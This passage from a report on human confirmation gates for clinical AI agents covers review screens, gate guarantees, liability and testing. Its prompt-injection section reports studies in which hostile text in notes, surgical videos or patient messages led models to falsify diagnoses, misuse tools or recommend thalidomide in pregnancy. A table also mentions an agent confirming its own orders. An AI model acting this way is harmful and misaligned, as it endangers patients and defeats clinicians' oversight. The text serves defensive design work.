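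The fourth group, whose doctors got prompts about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, reached 71.7%. Each group had 24 doctors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But it makes sense that a prompt works better when the doctor has something specific to reconsider.

A doctor can disagree with the agent only if they have an opinion before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced their reliance on the AI. Deciding first does not always prevent over-reliance, though. The doctors in Chanda's study also answered first and still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases with a seemingly supportive citation. Deciding first also takes up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

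For most orders, the software can check the agent's proposal against the doctor's original request. If Dr Lee types "give 20 of potassium" and the agent proposes 40, the screen should stop and point out the difference. For a few dangerous drugs, the screen could ask for the doctor's intended dose before showing the agent's, and warn the doctor only if the two differ. This would take a doctor who agrees with the agent a few extra seconds.

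Confirming orders one at a time gives each at least a moment of attention, but 14 separate screens for one patient are tedious and can hide how the orders fit together. For example, a potassium dose and the blood test that checks its effect should appear on the same screen, so that the doctor can notice if the test is missing.

A reasonable compromise is to let the doctor confirm related orders for one patient together, provided that each order is fully visible and the doctor can remove any of them. High-risk orders should still need their own confirmation. Batches across patients are riskier because the doctor has to switch to a new set of facts on every line. If a hospital thinks some renewals are safe enough to go unread, it should delegate them openly under written limits.

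**Matching effort to risk.** The opinion article *From digital servitude to AI residents* (2026) recommends adding "cognitive friction" at high-risk transitions while the agent handles low-risk, routine preparation. The wrong-patient trials support this indirectly, because extra effort reduced errors but was too burdensome to require everywhere. A hospital might use three levels: one click for a routine blood test, a typed dose for potassium or insulin, and a typed dose plus a second factor for an opioid.

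Requiring stricter confirmation for dangerous orders means the hospital has to predict which orders are dangerous, and a harmless-looking order can hurt an unusual patient. A builder can partly address this by making confirmation stricter when the patient's condition raises the risk. For example, the same painkiller might need one click for most patients but a typed dose for those with poor kidney function. The server should decide which confirmation is needed from the patient's record, and each rule should apply rarely enough that doctors don't start typing the dose by reflex.

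Rejecting an order should take one click, just like confirming it. If rejecting opens a form with three required fields, tired doctors will confirm orders they doubt. The screen can offer a short list of reasons after a rejection, such as "wrong dose" or "already done", but choosing one should be optional. The hospital will lose some information about the agent's mistakes, but it would lose more if doctors stopped rejecting orders.

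The doctor should also be able to correct a dose on the same screen. If the only choices are to accept 40 mEq or to reject it and start again in the EHR, accepting the flawed order takes less work than correcting it. In the Kyoto trial, the doctors could edit the drafts freely, and the improvement came from those edits.

Making rejection easy carries a risk, because doctors may reject correct proposals. In Chanda's study, when doctors had the wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they kept their own in more than a third of cases. A screen that made doctors generally suspicious would lead them to reject more of these correct answers. The review should help doctors distinguish good proposals from bad ones, which again depends on how easily they can check the facts.

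### Two screens for one potassium order

Suppose the agent again proposes 40 mEq of potassium for Dr Lee's patient, but the patient's creatinine has doubled in two days, which means the kidneys are clearing less from the blood. The patient also takes spironolactone, which raises potassium. Forty mEq might now push the level too high, even though the order has the right patient, a valid code and a dose within the hospital's usual limits.

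A poor screen might look like this:

```
AI RECOMMENDATIONS                        Checks passed ✓

Hypokalaemia detected. Oral replacement is indicated, in
line with hospital protocol and current evidence.

  [x] Potassium chloride, standard replacement dose
  [x] Continue current medications

            [ CONFIRM ALL ]         More options...
```

Nearly everything on the confirmation screen is true, but the screen is nearly useless for catching the mistake. The doctor can't see who the patient is, what the dose is or when the laboratory measured the potassium. The boxes are already ticked. "Continue current medications" covers the spironolactone without naming it. A doctor who wants to change something has to look under "More options".

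A better screen for the same order:

```
[photo]  RUTH ALVAREZ    71, female    Ward 4, bed 12

NEW ORDER    Potassium chloride 40 mEq, by mouth, one dose
             No other active potassium order

Potassium    3.1 mmol/L    today 9:00    (2 days ago: 3.8)
Creatinine   2.1 mg/dL     today 9:00    (2 days ago: 1.0)
Also taking  Spironolactone 25 mg daily (raises potassium)

You asked:   "replace potassium if low"
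Not included: repeat potassium test

Type the dose to confirm:  [____] mEq

[ Confirm ]     [ Edit ]     [ Reject ]     Agent's reasoning
```

The creatinine and the spironolactone appear because the hospital's list for potassium requires them, whether or not the agent considered them. The line about the missing test also comes from that list, because the agent can't be relied on to report its own omissions. Dr Lee can see within a few seconds that the patient's kidney function has deteriorated, then cut the dose to 20 mEq and add the blood test.

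This screen takes longer to read, and even a careful doctor would start to skim if there were 60 of them a day. For an A1c order, it should shrink to three or four lines. It also won't help if the doctor types 40 without looking further up. Nobody has compared these two layouts in a trial, and a hospital should test its own version with real clinicians and planted errors before relying on it.

### Reviewing later instead of on the spot

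All of these designs assume that the doctor looks at a proposal in the middle of other work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Google of an alternative in which the doctor reviews proposals afterwards, as a separate task.

The AI system g-AMIE interviews a patient by text. It asks about symptoms and history but must not offer a diagnosis or personal medical advice, and a second AI agent checks that each reply follows this rule. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. None of this goes to the patient until a primary care doctor has reviewed it.

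Vedadi and colleagues interviewed ten outpatient physicians and then designed an interface for the doctor, which they call a clinician cockpit. It shows the full transcript of the patient interview on the left, the note in the middle and the drafted message to the patient on the right. The doctor can edit every part of the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

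In a randomised study with patient actors and 60 scenarios, researchers compared g-AMIE with one group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and another of primary care doctors with less than five years' experience. Both groups did the interviews under the same restrictions as g-AMIE, and more experienced doctors reviewed the work of g-AMIE and both groups. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE's interviews, notes and proposed plans higher than those of either group, and the final decisions after review were better too. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took doctors less time than complete consultations had taken in earlier research.

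The comparison somewhat favors g-AMIE, because clinicians don't normally take a history while avoiding all advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The time saving comes from a comparison with a different study. More importantly for supervised mode, better final decisions may result from better drafts, so they don't show that the reviewing doctors caught g-AMIE's mistakes. One such mistake was a note that failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care.

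A confirmation gate can hold proposals safely in the backend until the doctor has a protected half-hour to read them more carefully than they could while walking between patients. But by then the patient has usually gone home, so the doctor can't ask a quick question, and the facts may have changed. An A1c test or a routine referral can wait until the afternoon, but treatment for a potassium of 3.1 in a hospital patient probably shouldn't.

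A doctor reviewing a proposed order for 40 mEq of potassium may not know whether the dose is right until somebody has examined the patient. If the screen offers only Confirm and Reject, the doctor has to guess. A third choice, such as "See the patient first", would keep the proposal open, assign the visit to a named person and set a deadline for it.

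## What a confirmation gate guarantees and what it does not

Even with an excellent review screen, the server can check only that an authorised clinician confirmed an order, not whether the clinician was right to do so. This check is still useful, but a hospital needs to know exactly what it covers before relying on it.

### The guarantee

Suppose an agent prepares a write of a gated type and the backend commits it to the EHR. If the gate works, a clinician confirmed that write, and all of the following are true:

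- The clinician had signed in and was entitled to make this write for this patient.
- The confirmation covered exactly the content that went to the EHR.
- It came before the commit and had not expired.
- No other commit used it.

This guarantee holds whatever the model does. Even if the agent misreads the chart, follows a malicious instruction or runs on a new, untested model, the potassium order can't become active until someone like Dr Lee confirms it. Tallam argues from the structure of a similar design that its guarantees hold, but doesn't formally prove them. Most hospitals won't have a formal proof for their own gates either, so a bug in the gate's code can still break the guarantee.

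The gate guarantees that every committed write was confirmed, which would hold even if the server refused every order. It does not guarantee that a confirmed write reaches the EHR, or that the agent proposes every write the patient needs.

### Four assumptions behind it

Even correct gate code depends on conditions elsewhere in the hospital's systems:

| Assumption | How it might fail | What follows |
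|---|---|---|
| The agent's writes have no other route to the EHR | An old scheduling connection still has a credential that can create orders | Orders reach the EHR without a confirmation |
| The identity system is sound | Dr Lee walks away from a signed-in workstation and a colleague clicks Confirm | Someone who may not prescribe approves a drug in Dr Lee's name |
| The agent cannot reach the confirmation channel | The agent operates a browser in the doctor's session | The agent confirms its own orders |
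| The hospital classified its writes correctly | The list of ungated writes includes every kind of appointment change | The agent cancels an urgent cancer appointment without asking anyone |

Security engineers call the first requirement "complete mediation", meaning every access must pass a check. Tallam takes the term from Saltzer and Schroeder's classic list of security principles.

The hospital can find an order that bypassed the gate by comparing the agent's orders in the EHR with the backend's confirmations, because that order has no matching confirmation. If a colleague or the agent clicks Confirm in Dr Lee's session, the failure is much harder to find because the record looks normal, with Dr Lee's name, the right hash and a used token. The hospital may learn of the problem only when Dr Lee denies having seen the order.

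If the hospital has misclassified a write, the guarantee still holds but doesn't cover that write, even if it causes harm. No log will show an error, because the software correctly applied the hospital's classification.

### What can still go wrong when the gate works

**A confirmed order can be wrong.** If Dr Lee confirms 40 mEq of potassium for a patient whose kidneys are failing, the commit still meets every condition of the guarantee.

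**The clinician may not have read what they confirmed.** Fortune (2025) reports that an AI tool added false diagnoses to an NHS patient's record. Such tools require a clinician to review the output before it enters the record, but the practice apparently failed to address the errors first. A confirmation gate might have made someone check the output, but it might equally have added a valid confirmation to the same false diagnoses.

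**The agent may fail to propose something the patient needs.** Suppose a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, needs an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The agent proposes the antibiotic, and a doctor confirms it. Nobody orders the extra clotting test, because the agent didn't propose one and the doctor was thinking about the infection. The patient could bleed even though clinicians properly confirmed every write to the record.

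**Reads can leak data.** If the agent looks up a drug interaction on an outside website and includes the patient's name and HIV medicines in the search, it has disclosed a diagnosis without writing anything to the EHR. Attackers can exploit reads too. BJGP Life, a blog for general practitioners, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, that could expose sensitive information without the user clicking on anything. A gate on writes stops neither kind of leak, so the hospital has to restrict what the agent can read and where it can send data.

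**Ungated actions can do harm.** A hospital might let the agent send fixed reminders without confirmation, including one that tells patients to fast before a blood test. A patient with diabetes who skips breakfast but takes their usual insulin could develop dangerously low blood sugar. Nobody would have checked whether the reminder, though fine for most patients, was safe for this one.

**Acceptable orders can be unsafe together.** Over two weeks, three doctors might each confirm one proposal for the same patient: lisinopril for blood pressure, a diuretic for swollen ankles and ibuprofen for a sore knee. Each order can be reasonable alone, but together the drugs can injure the kidneys. Tallam makes a similar point about security, where a series of permitted actions can add up to something that nobody authorised. Tallam proposes that each decision depend on what the agent did earlier in the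 session. That wouldn't help here because the three orders came from three sessions. The backend therefore has to check each new drug against the patient's whole medication list.

A confirmation gate can delay urgent care because it holds each order until a clinician confirms it. An agent might propose antibiotics for suspected sepsis while the only doctor who can confirm them is in surgery. Without the agent, the nurse would probably have phoned another doctor, but a nurse who sees the prepared order may assume that someone is already handling it. Urgent proposals therefore need a short deadline and a second person to alert, and staff need to know that they can bypass the agent.

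### Prompt injection through the record

A medical record contains text from many sources, including patients, other hospitals and referral letters. An agent reading the record may treat some of that text as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Some attacks come from the person using the agent, but for an agent that reads records, text written by someone else is the greater worry because the doctor may never look at it.

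Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested such attacks on an application that writes medical reports, using invented patients. The original version gave one agent access to every tool. A redesigned version divided the work among several agents, each with a short list of permitted tools, and screened report requests for signs of an attack. Kearns placed hostile text in visit notes and in records the agent retrieved by search, and ran the same attacks on both versions with five small commercial models.

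| Aim of the attack | Attempts on each version | Succeeded, original | Succeeded, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reported Covid-19 diagnosis | 80 | 47 | 32 |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Make the agent misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 10 | 0 |

The redesign stopped every attempt to misuse a tool, and none of the three remaining disclosures exposed a patient's record. It did much less to protect the diagnosis. When the hostile text was in the visit notes, attacks on the diagnosis succeeded 23 times out of 30 before the redesign and 22 times after it.

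The tool attacks show why a confirmation gate is worth building. In six of the seven attacks that the redesign stopped, the model still tried to make the forbidden call, but the list of permitted tools blocked it. A gate can block an injected order in the same way, whether or not the model has been fooled. But the agent's job was to report a diagnosis, so no list of permitted tools could stop it from reporting a false one. Likewise, an agent in supervised mode has the job of proposing orders, so such a list can't stop it from proposing a wrong one. Kearns didn't test a confirmation gate or include human reviewers, so it is unknown how many of the false diagnoses a doctor would have noticed.

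Images can carry instructions too. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips of surgery, with questions about things such as bleeding or a forgotten sponge. With misleading text visible throughout the clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, and from 74% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Less conspicuous text also reduced accuracy. The study used videos, not scanned letters or X-rays, but an agent that reads text in a scan has the same weakness in principle.

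In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small models. When they tampered with the patient's message on its way to the model, the model gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 when they left it unchanged. In a smaller test on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 14 of 15 attempts led the model to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

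Asking the model to reconsider was a weak safeguard. The unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations after the simulated patient asked about safety. A doctor who doubts a proposal should therefore check the chart and not just ask the agent whether it is sure.

These success rates don't predict what would happen in a hospital. Lee and colleagues altered the user's own message, which a model has more reason to trust than a line in an old letter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest outside medicine in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models, but in only 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and may resist attacks better. But a large hospital's agent would read thousands of documents a day, so even a low success rate would matter if an attacker kept trying.

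False text can mislead a model even if it contains no instructions to the model. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes research in which nine models read real discharge summaries, each with one invented recommendation added. One summary told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The models frequently repeated such advice. An honest mistake in a letter could have the same effect, and a filter that looks for hidden commands wouldn't find it.

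In supervised mode, an injected order becomes a proposal that a doctor has to confirm. This is a big improvement when the order is absurd, such as an opioid for a patient with a cold, but it helps less when the false text is plausible. If a forged letter says that a cardiologist has doubled a patient's dose, the agent may propose the higher dose and cite the letter as its source. The doctor then sees an order that looks sensible and has a supporting document. Builders can help by showing where each fact came from, so that the doctor can tell whether it is a result from the hospital's own laboratory or a claim in an uploaded letter.

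Injected text can also stop the agent from proposing a write. If a note falsely states that another clinic has already done the A1c test, the agent may reasonably decide not to order one, leaving no order for the gate to hold. The gate also does not prevent disclosure through a read.

### How many errors remain

A simple calculation shows what the automatic checks and the clinician's review might achieve together. The figures are assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow:

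1. The agent makes 1,000 proposals, and 5% of them are wrong. That is 50 errors.
2. Automatic checks stop 60% of the errors, or 30. Twenty are left.
3. Clinicians catch half of those 20. The other 10 reach the EHR.

The number of committed errors is N × e × (1 − a) × (1 − c), where N is the number of proposals, e is the share that are wrong, a is the share of errors that the checks stop, and c is the share of the remaining errors that clinicians catch. In this example, that is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10.

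In the formula, c is the share of errors that doctors catch among those that have already passed the software's checks. A hospital could easily get c wrong by testing its doctors on a mixture that includes obvious errors. If they catch half of the mixture, setting c to 50% is right only when they are as good at finding errors that pass the checks as errors that the software stops.

Suppose that doctors would catch 25 of the 50 errors if they reviewed all of them. The result depends on which 25:

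| How the two layers relate | Caught by doctors among the 30 that the checks stop | Caught by doctors among the 20 that get through | Committed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors find what the software misses | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Partly the same weaknesses | 21 | 4 | 16 |
| Doctors miss everything the software misses | 25 | 0 | 20 |

In the last row the review adds nothing, although a test on all 50 errors would still show doctors catching half.

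A hospital's automatic checks and its doctors seem likely to miss some of the same errors. Both can easily spot a tenfold overdose but may miss a plausible order for the wrong treatment. Ghafouri found that combining six AI judges raised the discrimination score only from 0.81 to about 0.85, because they mostly missed the same errors. Adding a rule-based checker helped much more because it had different weaknesses. Ghafouri also cites research in which AI judges of clinical notes were close to chance at spotting omissions, which human reviewers find difficult too. Nobody has measured how far the errors missed by automatic checks and doctors overlap, and the overlap could easily matter more than a small improvement in either.

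Clinicians may not catch even half of the errors. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages, no planted error was noticed by more than 7 of the 20 doctors. At that rate, at least 13 of the 20 remaining errors would reach the EHR. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* provides the closest figures from real care, based on an AI adviser used at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found harmful advice in 115 of them, and in 67 of those cases the advice appeared in the final notes. Clinicians therefore kept out 48, or 42%. At that rate, about 12 of the 20 errors would get through.

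Doctors also make mistakes when they write orders themselves. If the same doctors would have made 15 errors in 1,000 comparable orders, the supervised agent's ten errors are an improvement, but not if they would have made 4. The comparison has to use similar patients and the same definition of an error. It also has to count orders that somebody should have placed but didn't, since the 1,000 proposals leave these out. Severity matters too, because ten unnecessary A1c tests do less harm than one insulin overdose.

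A comparable error rate for doctors is hard to find. The rate of 2.0 wrong-patient orders per 1,000 at the New York emergency departments covers only one kind of mistake. The Kenyan study comes closer to a fair comparison because it also covers the clinicians' own errors. In 118 encounters, the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient that was completely gone from the final version. Harmful advice got through in 67, so the clinics may have been safer overall with the tool. But the counts don't show which risks were more serious, and the tool gave advice on notes and didn't prepare orders.

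### Who is responsible after the click

If one of those ten errors injures a patient, the backend's records will show which doctor confirmed the order. Most professional guidance treats the decision as that doctor's. The General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* tells doctors in the UK that they are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* tells doctors that they are responsible for all their clinical decisions and actions. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* considers it clear that surgeons own their decisions in current practice, but leaves open whether others might share the fault when an AI recommendation was flawed.

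According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts also hold the professional responsible when AI makes a suggestion and a person confirms or rejects it. A doctor who negligently follows a flawed recommendation is in much the same position as one who misreads a test. The pharmacist who checks the prescription afterwards is responsible too, since the UK regulator holds that pharmacy professionals remain "personally accountable" (*Pharmacy regulator publishes AI position statement*, The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026).

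There is a good case for holding doctors responsible for the orders they confirm. A doctor can examine the patient, ask a colleague or refuse the order, and the agent can't answer to a patient or a regulator for what happened. If confirming an order carried no responsibility, it would be hard to call the confirmation a professional decision.

The opposing view is that confirmation can put the blame on someone who could do little to prevent the error. The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) warns that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing claims for defects in products they don't control. The society defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in sharing the cost with developers, but its legal point doesn't depend on that interest. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 mainly covers physical goods, so a patient harmed by faulty software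 may find it much easier to sue the doctor.

A doctor also takes a risk by refusing the AI's advice. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* describes a "double bind" in American malpractice law, in which physicians are responsible both for following harmful advice and for ignoring helpful advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the same risk.

Dividing liability can be difficult. In one of the society's hypothetical cases, a GP follows an AI recommendation to raise the warfarin dose of a patient who has just had diarrhoea and vomiting, and a week later the patient has a serious bleed. The society accepts that the GP remains responsible for prescribing but argues that the developer should share the liability. That seems fair, because the GP could have questioned a higher dose for someone who had just been ill, and the developer sold a dosing tool that recommended a dangerous dose.

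How far the clinician is responsible for a confirmed error depends largely on whether they had a realistic chance of catching it. If the screen shows that the patient's creatinine has doubled and Dr Lee confirms the potassium anyway, it is reasonable to call that Dr Lee's decision. That is much less reasonable if a bug removed the creatinine from the screen, or if the hospital allowed 30 seconds for each proposal. Liu and Liu require authorisation to be informed as well as explicit, and a click proves only that it was explicit. The General Medical Council expects the people who create, test and update a tool to remain responsible for that work, so its guidance leaves room for this distinction. But *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks don't settle what level of review remains meaningful or how to allocate accountability when AI contributes to harm.

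There are few real cases so far. HSJ (2026), a health service news outlet, reports that the General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. Two of the 2025 complaints led to investigations. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Pulse (2026) reports that in June NHS Resolution was also drafting guidance on liability, and that NHS England has told practices they "may still be liable" for claims arising from AI transcription software.

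EU member states have until December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software as a product and bars companies from excluding their liability by contract. Courts may presume a defect if one is at least probable and the case is too technically complex for the patient to prove it. The Medical Protection Society expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December but not in the rest of the UK, where the Law Commission is reviewing product liability.

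A 2025 white paper that the society's foundation helped produce recommends that AI tools give clinicians information, not recommendations, until the law changes. That would rule out supervised mode, because a proposal is a recommendation written as a finished order. Clinicians would also lose whatever benefit they get from having their orders prepared.

A hospital that wants to keep the proposals can at least make its records fair to the clinician. By default, the backend records that Dr Lee confirmed the order at 9:12 but not who decided that one doctor should review 60 proposals in half an hour. The hospital should also record how many proposals were waiting and who approved the list of gated writes, the screen's contents and the expected workload.

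*Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, with a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it. Typing a reason 60 times a day would soon become a formality. Requiring one makes more sense for the few orders where the risk is high or the clinician overrode a warning, because a court is most likely to ask about those.

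## Testing the gate and watching it in use

Before launch, a hospital can check that its gate blocks unconfirmed orders by trying to get some past it. It takes longer to learn how good the agent's proposals are and whether doctors read them, because both depend on real patients and ordinary working days. The hospital should therefore test the server first, then run the agent without showing anyone its proposals, and then let a small group of doctors use it.

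### Trying to get an order past the server

A negative test attempts something the software should refuse. These tests use the potassium order, and the last column shows what is wrong if the EHR accepts the attempt.

| Attempt | Expected result | If the order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Commit a proposal that nobody has confirmed | The server refuses because the proposal is not in the confirmed state | The gate doesn't cover this route |
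| Confirm as a nurse who may not prescribe | The server refuses the confirmation | The server checks who signed in but not what they may sign |
| Confirm 40 mEq, then change the stored order to 400 | The server cancels the token and alerts an engineer | The approval covers a proposal number, whatever the proposal contains |
| Use a token after it has expired | The server refuses | The server ignores the time limit or trusts the wrong clock |
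| Send one valid token twice at the same moment | The EHR receives exactly one order | A double-click could give the patient two doses |
| File a potassium result of 5.2 after the confirmation | The server returns the proposal to review | The server doesn't look for newer results |
| Create an order in the EHR with the agent's own credential | The EHR refuses | The agent can go around the gate |
| Stop the audit database from saving entries | The server sends nothing and shows the doctor an error | Orders can reach patients without a trace |

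When the server refuses an order, the tester should also check the EHR before passing the test, because faulty software can report an error after saving the order. The test set also needs one valid, confirmed order that succeeds, since a crashed server would pass nearly every other test.

OWASP warns that developers often add a new authorisation method to old code and leave the old method working. If a hospital starts to require a second factor for opioids, a tester should send the old one-click confirmation and check that the server rejects it.

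The hospital should run these tests at every release and after any change to the EHR, the sign-in system or a credential, because these changes can open a route around the gate even when its own code hasn't changed. Most of the tests should be run on a copy of the system with invented patients. The hospital also has to repeat the direct call to the EHR on the live system, using a test patient, because a copy normally has its own credentials.

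HealthClaw automates part of this work. Health Samurai's *We standardized how to get health data* describes a command that grades a running installation on seven properties, including human confirmation, extra authorisation for writes and an audit trail that nobody can edit. The developers run the same check before accepting any code change. A permanent test now checks for the bug in which a failed audit entry undid a write but the system still reported success.

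The demonstration installation scores seven out of seven, even though a caller can forge HealthClaw's confirmation header. A builder therefore needs two tests, one that omits the confirmation and one that forges it.

### Running the agent silently

In a silent trial, the agent works on current patients, but the backend only records its proposals and does not show them to anyone treating those patients. The hospital then compares the proposals with what the clinicians did. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this step for high-risk uses because it tests accuracy and safety without exposing patients to the output.

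Good results on old data can disappear in a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants had a blocked kidney. Its AUC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted from the development data. After the researchers corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. An agent could have similar trouble if the hospital's laboratory files potassium under a local code that the test data did not contain.

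Agents are harder to run silently than prediction models. A prediction model can run on every patient, but an agent in supervised mode usually waits for a doctor's request, and doctors won't type requests to a tool they can't see. The hospital has to start the agent some other way, for instance whenever a potassium result comes back below 3.5. The hospital also has to limit the agent to what was in the record at that moment, because an agent that runs an hour late may find the doctor's own order and copy it.

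Suppose the agent proposes 40 mEq where the doctor gave 20. The agent may have missed the patient's failing kidneys, or the doctor may have given too little. Clinicians who don't know which order came from the agent should therefore judge the disagreements. They should also judge a sample of the agreements, because the agent and the doctor can make the same mistake.

Researchers often skip this step. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and found 75 that described such trials. Nearly all reported technical measures such as precision, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true. The review found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, calls the lack of guidance "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*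 (2026).

Silent evaluations have no standard length. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* looked at models that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate, and their silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months. For an agent, the number of proposals of each type probably matters more than the number of months. A busy ward might produce hundreds of potassium proposals in a few weeks but only a handful for a rare drug.

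The hospital also must decide what to do if the agent detects a potassium of 2.6 that nobody has treated. If the proposals sit unread until the end of the month, the hospital will have recorded a danger and ignored it. Somebody outside the treating team should review urgent proposals every day and be free to call the ward, even though such calls make the trial slightly less silent.

A silent trial gives the hospital an estimate of how often the agent is wrong and a collection of its real mistakes, both of which are useful once doctors start reviewing. It can't show whether doctors catch errors, because they never see the proposals. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial can't directly establish whether a tool reduces workload or reporting time.

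### Starting with one ward

A limited launch might cover one ward and two or three types of write, all gated. The hospital should write down beforehand which results would end the launch. OpenCoreEMR, which sells a records system, makes the same demand in its essay *Beyond "Automation Bias with a Human Signature"*. The essay describes a design the company had not yet shipped, so it offers arguments but no results.

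Duke gave Scout, its record search tool, a limited launch. Yeh and colleagues studied who adopted it, what they used it for and how the hospital governed it, but not task performance or clinical outcomes. A hospital launching an agent that prepares orders has to measure both.

The launch also shows whether doctors have time for the reviews. If a doctor confirms 120 proposals a day and each takes 20 seconds, the reviews take 40 minutes. A doctor with only 20 minutes can spend an average of 10 seconds on each proposal. Difficult cases take longer. If 10 of the 120 need two minutes each because the doctor has to open the chart, the total rises from 40 minutes to about 57.

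Early results are likely to overstate how well the gate works, because the first users are often volunteers, they have few proposals to review, and the project team is nearby. A doctor who reads 15 proposals carefully may not read 120 as carefully, so the hospital should expand use in steps and measure again after each one.

### Reading the live numbers

The backend already records most of what a hospital needs to monitor the review, but every measure can be interpreted as either harmless or worrying.

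A low **rejection rate** may mean that the agent's proposals are good or that doctors have stopped reading them. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that a near-zero rate can be a sign of a "rubber stamp". The silent trial helps to distinguish the two. If 4% of the proposals were wrong in the trial, 1,000 similar proposals should contain about 40 errors. If doctors reject or correct only 10, they are probably missing most errors, unless the agent has improved or the patients have changed. A high rate can also mislead, because doctors reject correct orders that they have already placed themselves.

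**Edits** need sorting before anyone counts them. A changed dose suggests an error, while a reworded comment usually doesn't.

**Time per confirmation** is easy to record but hard to interpret. A doctor who leaves a proposal open for four minutes may be reading it carefully or talking on the phone. A short time can be fine if the doctor has just examined the patient. Medians are more useful than averages because a single proposal left open over lunch can distort an average.

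Confirmations that come faster than anyone could read the screen are easier to interpret. A doctor who reads four words a second needs 15 seconds to read a 60-word screen in full. One who knows the layout can safely skim it, but a confirmation after two seconds is still hard to explain. To allow for skimming, the hospital should time some careful reviewers and set a minimum review time for each type of write.

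OWASP's *Only business logic flow with all steps being processed* requires applications to accept only steps that take "realistic human time". In supervised mode, the server could block a confirmation that arrives within a fraction of a second, because software probably sent it. It's better to count other fast confirmations than to block them, because doctors forced to wait, say, 15 seconds would look at something else until the button worked.

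**Errors found later** show up in pharmacists' calls, incident reports and orders that somebody cancels soon after the commit. These errors matter most, but the count misses any that nobody noticed. The count can also rise because staff have become better at reporting.

A second clinician can fill part of this gap by re-reviewing a random sample of confirmed orders without seeing the first doctor's decision. OpenCoreEMR recommends this along with tracking review times and overrides. Re-review is slow and expensive, but it is the only one of these measures that directly detects errors the first doctor let through.

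### Planting errors on purpose

The hospital can also put a few deliberately wrong proposals in the queue and count how many the doctors catch. Airports test their baggage screeners this way, by projecting stored images of weapons and other threats into the X-rays of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of these images look artificial, which could undermine the test. The hospital can reduce this problem by reusing mistakes the agent made in the silent trial. It should use only errors that got past the automatic checks, since those are the ones doctors have to find.

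A planted error for a real patient is dangerous if it escapes, so the test needs several safeguards:

- The server marks the proposal as a test in a field that never reaches the browser. It issues no token for it, and the commit component separately refuses anything with that mark.
- The error is in the proposed order, never in the displayed results. A doctor might remember a false creatinine and act on it.
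- The doctor learns that it was a test immediately after deciding, or on closing the proposal without a decision.
- The test never replaces or delays a real proposal, and the hospital leaves out emergencies.
- Staff know that the hospital plants errors, though not when.

At every release, a tester should also confirm a planted error and check that nothing reaches the EHR. A hospital that can't meet these conditions can test doctors in a separate session with invented patients. This is safer, but people who know they are being tested tend to check more carefully.

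If 2% of the 120 daily proposals were planted, a doctor would see two or three a day and spend under a minute on them. One doctor would take about 25 working days to review 60 of them.

If the doctor catches all 60 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be about 5%. A doctor who misses a share p of such errors has a (1 − p)^60 chance of catching 60 in a row, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.049. The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this calculation. It puts the upper 95% limit at roughly 3/n after n attempts without a failure, which here is 3/60. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 planted errors, all caught. If the doctor missed 12 of the 60, the estimate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%.

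Pooling results from several doctors gives an answer sooner but can hide a doctor who misses nearly every planted error. The result also covers only the kinds of error that the hospital planted, so a test using sixty tenfold overdoses shows little about whether doctors notice a missing blood test.

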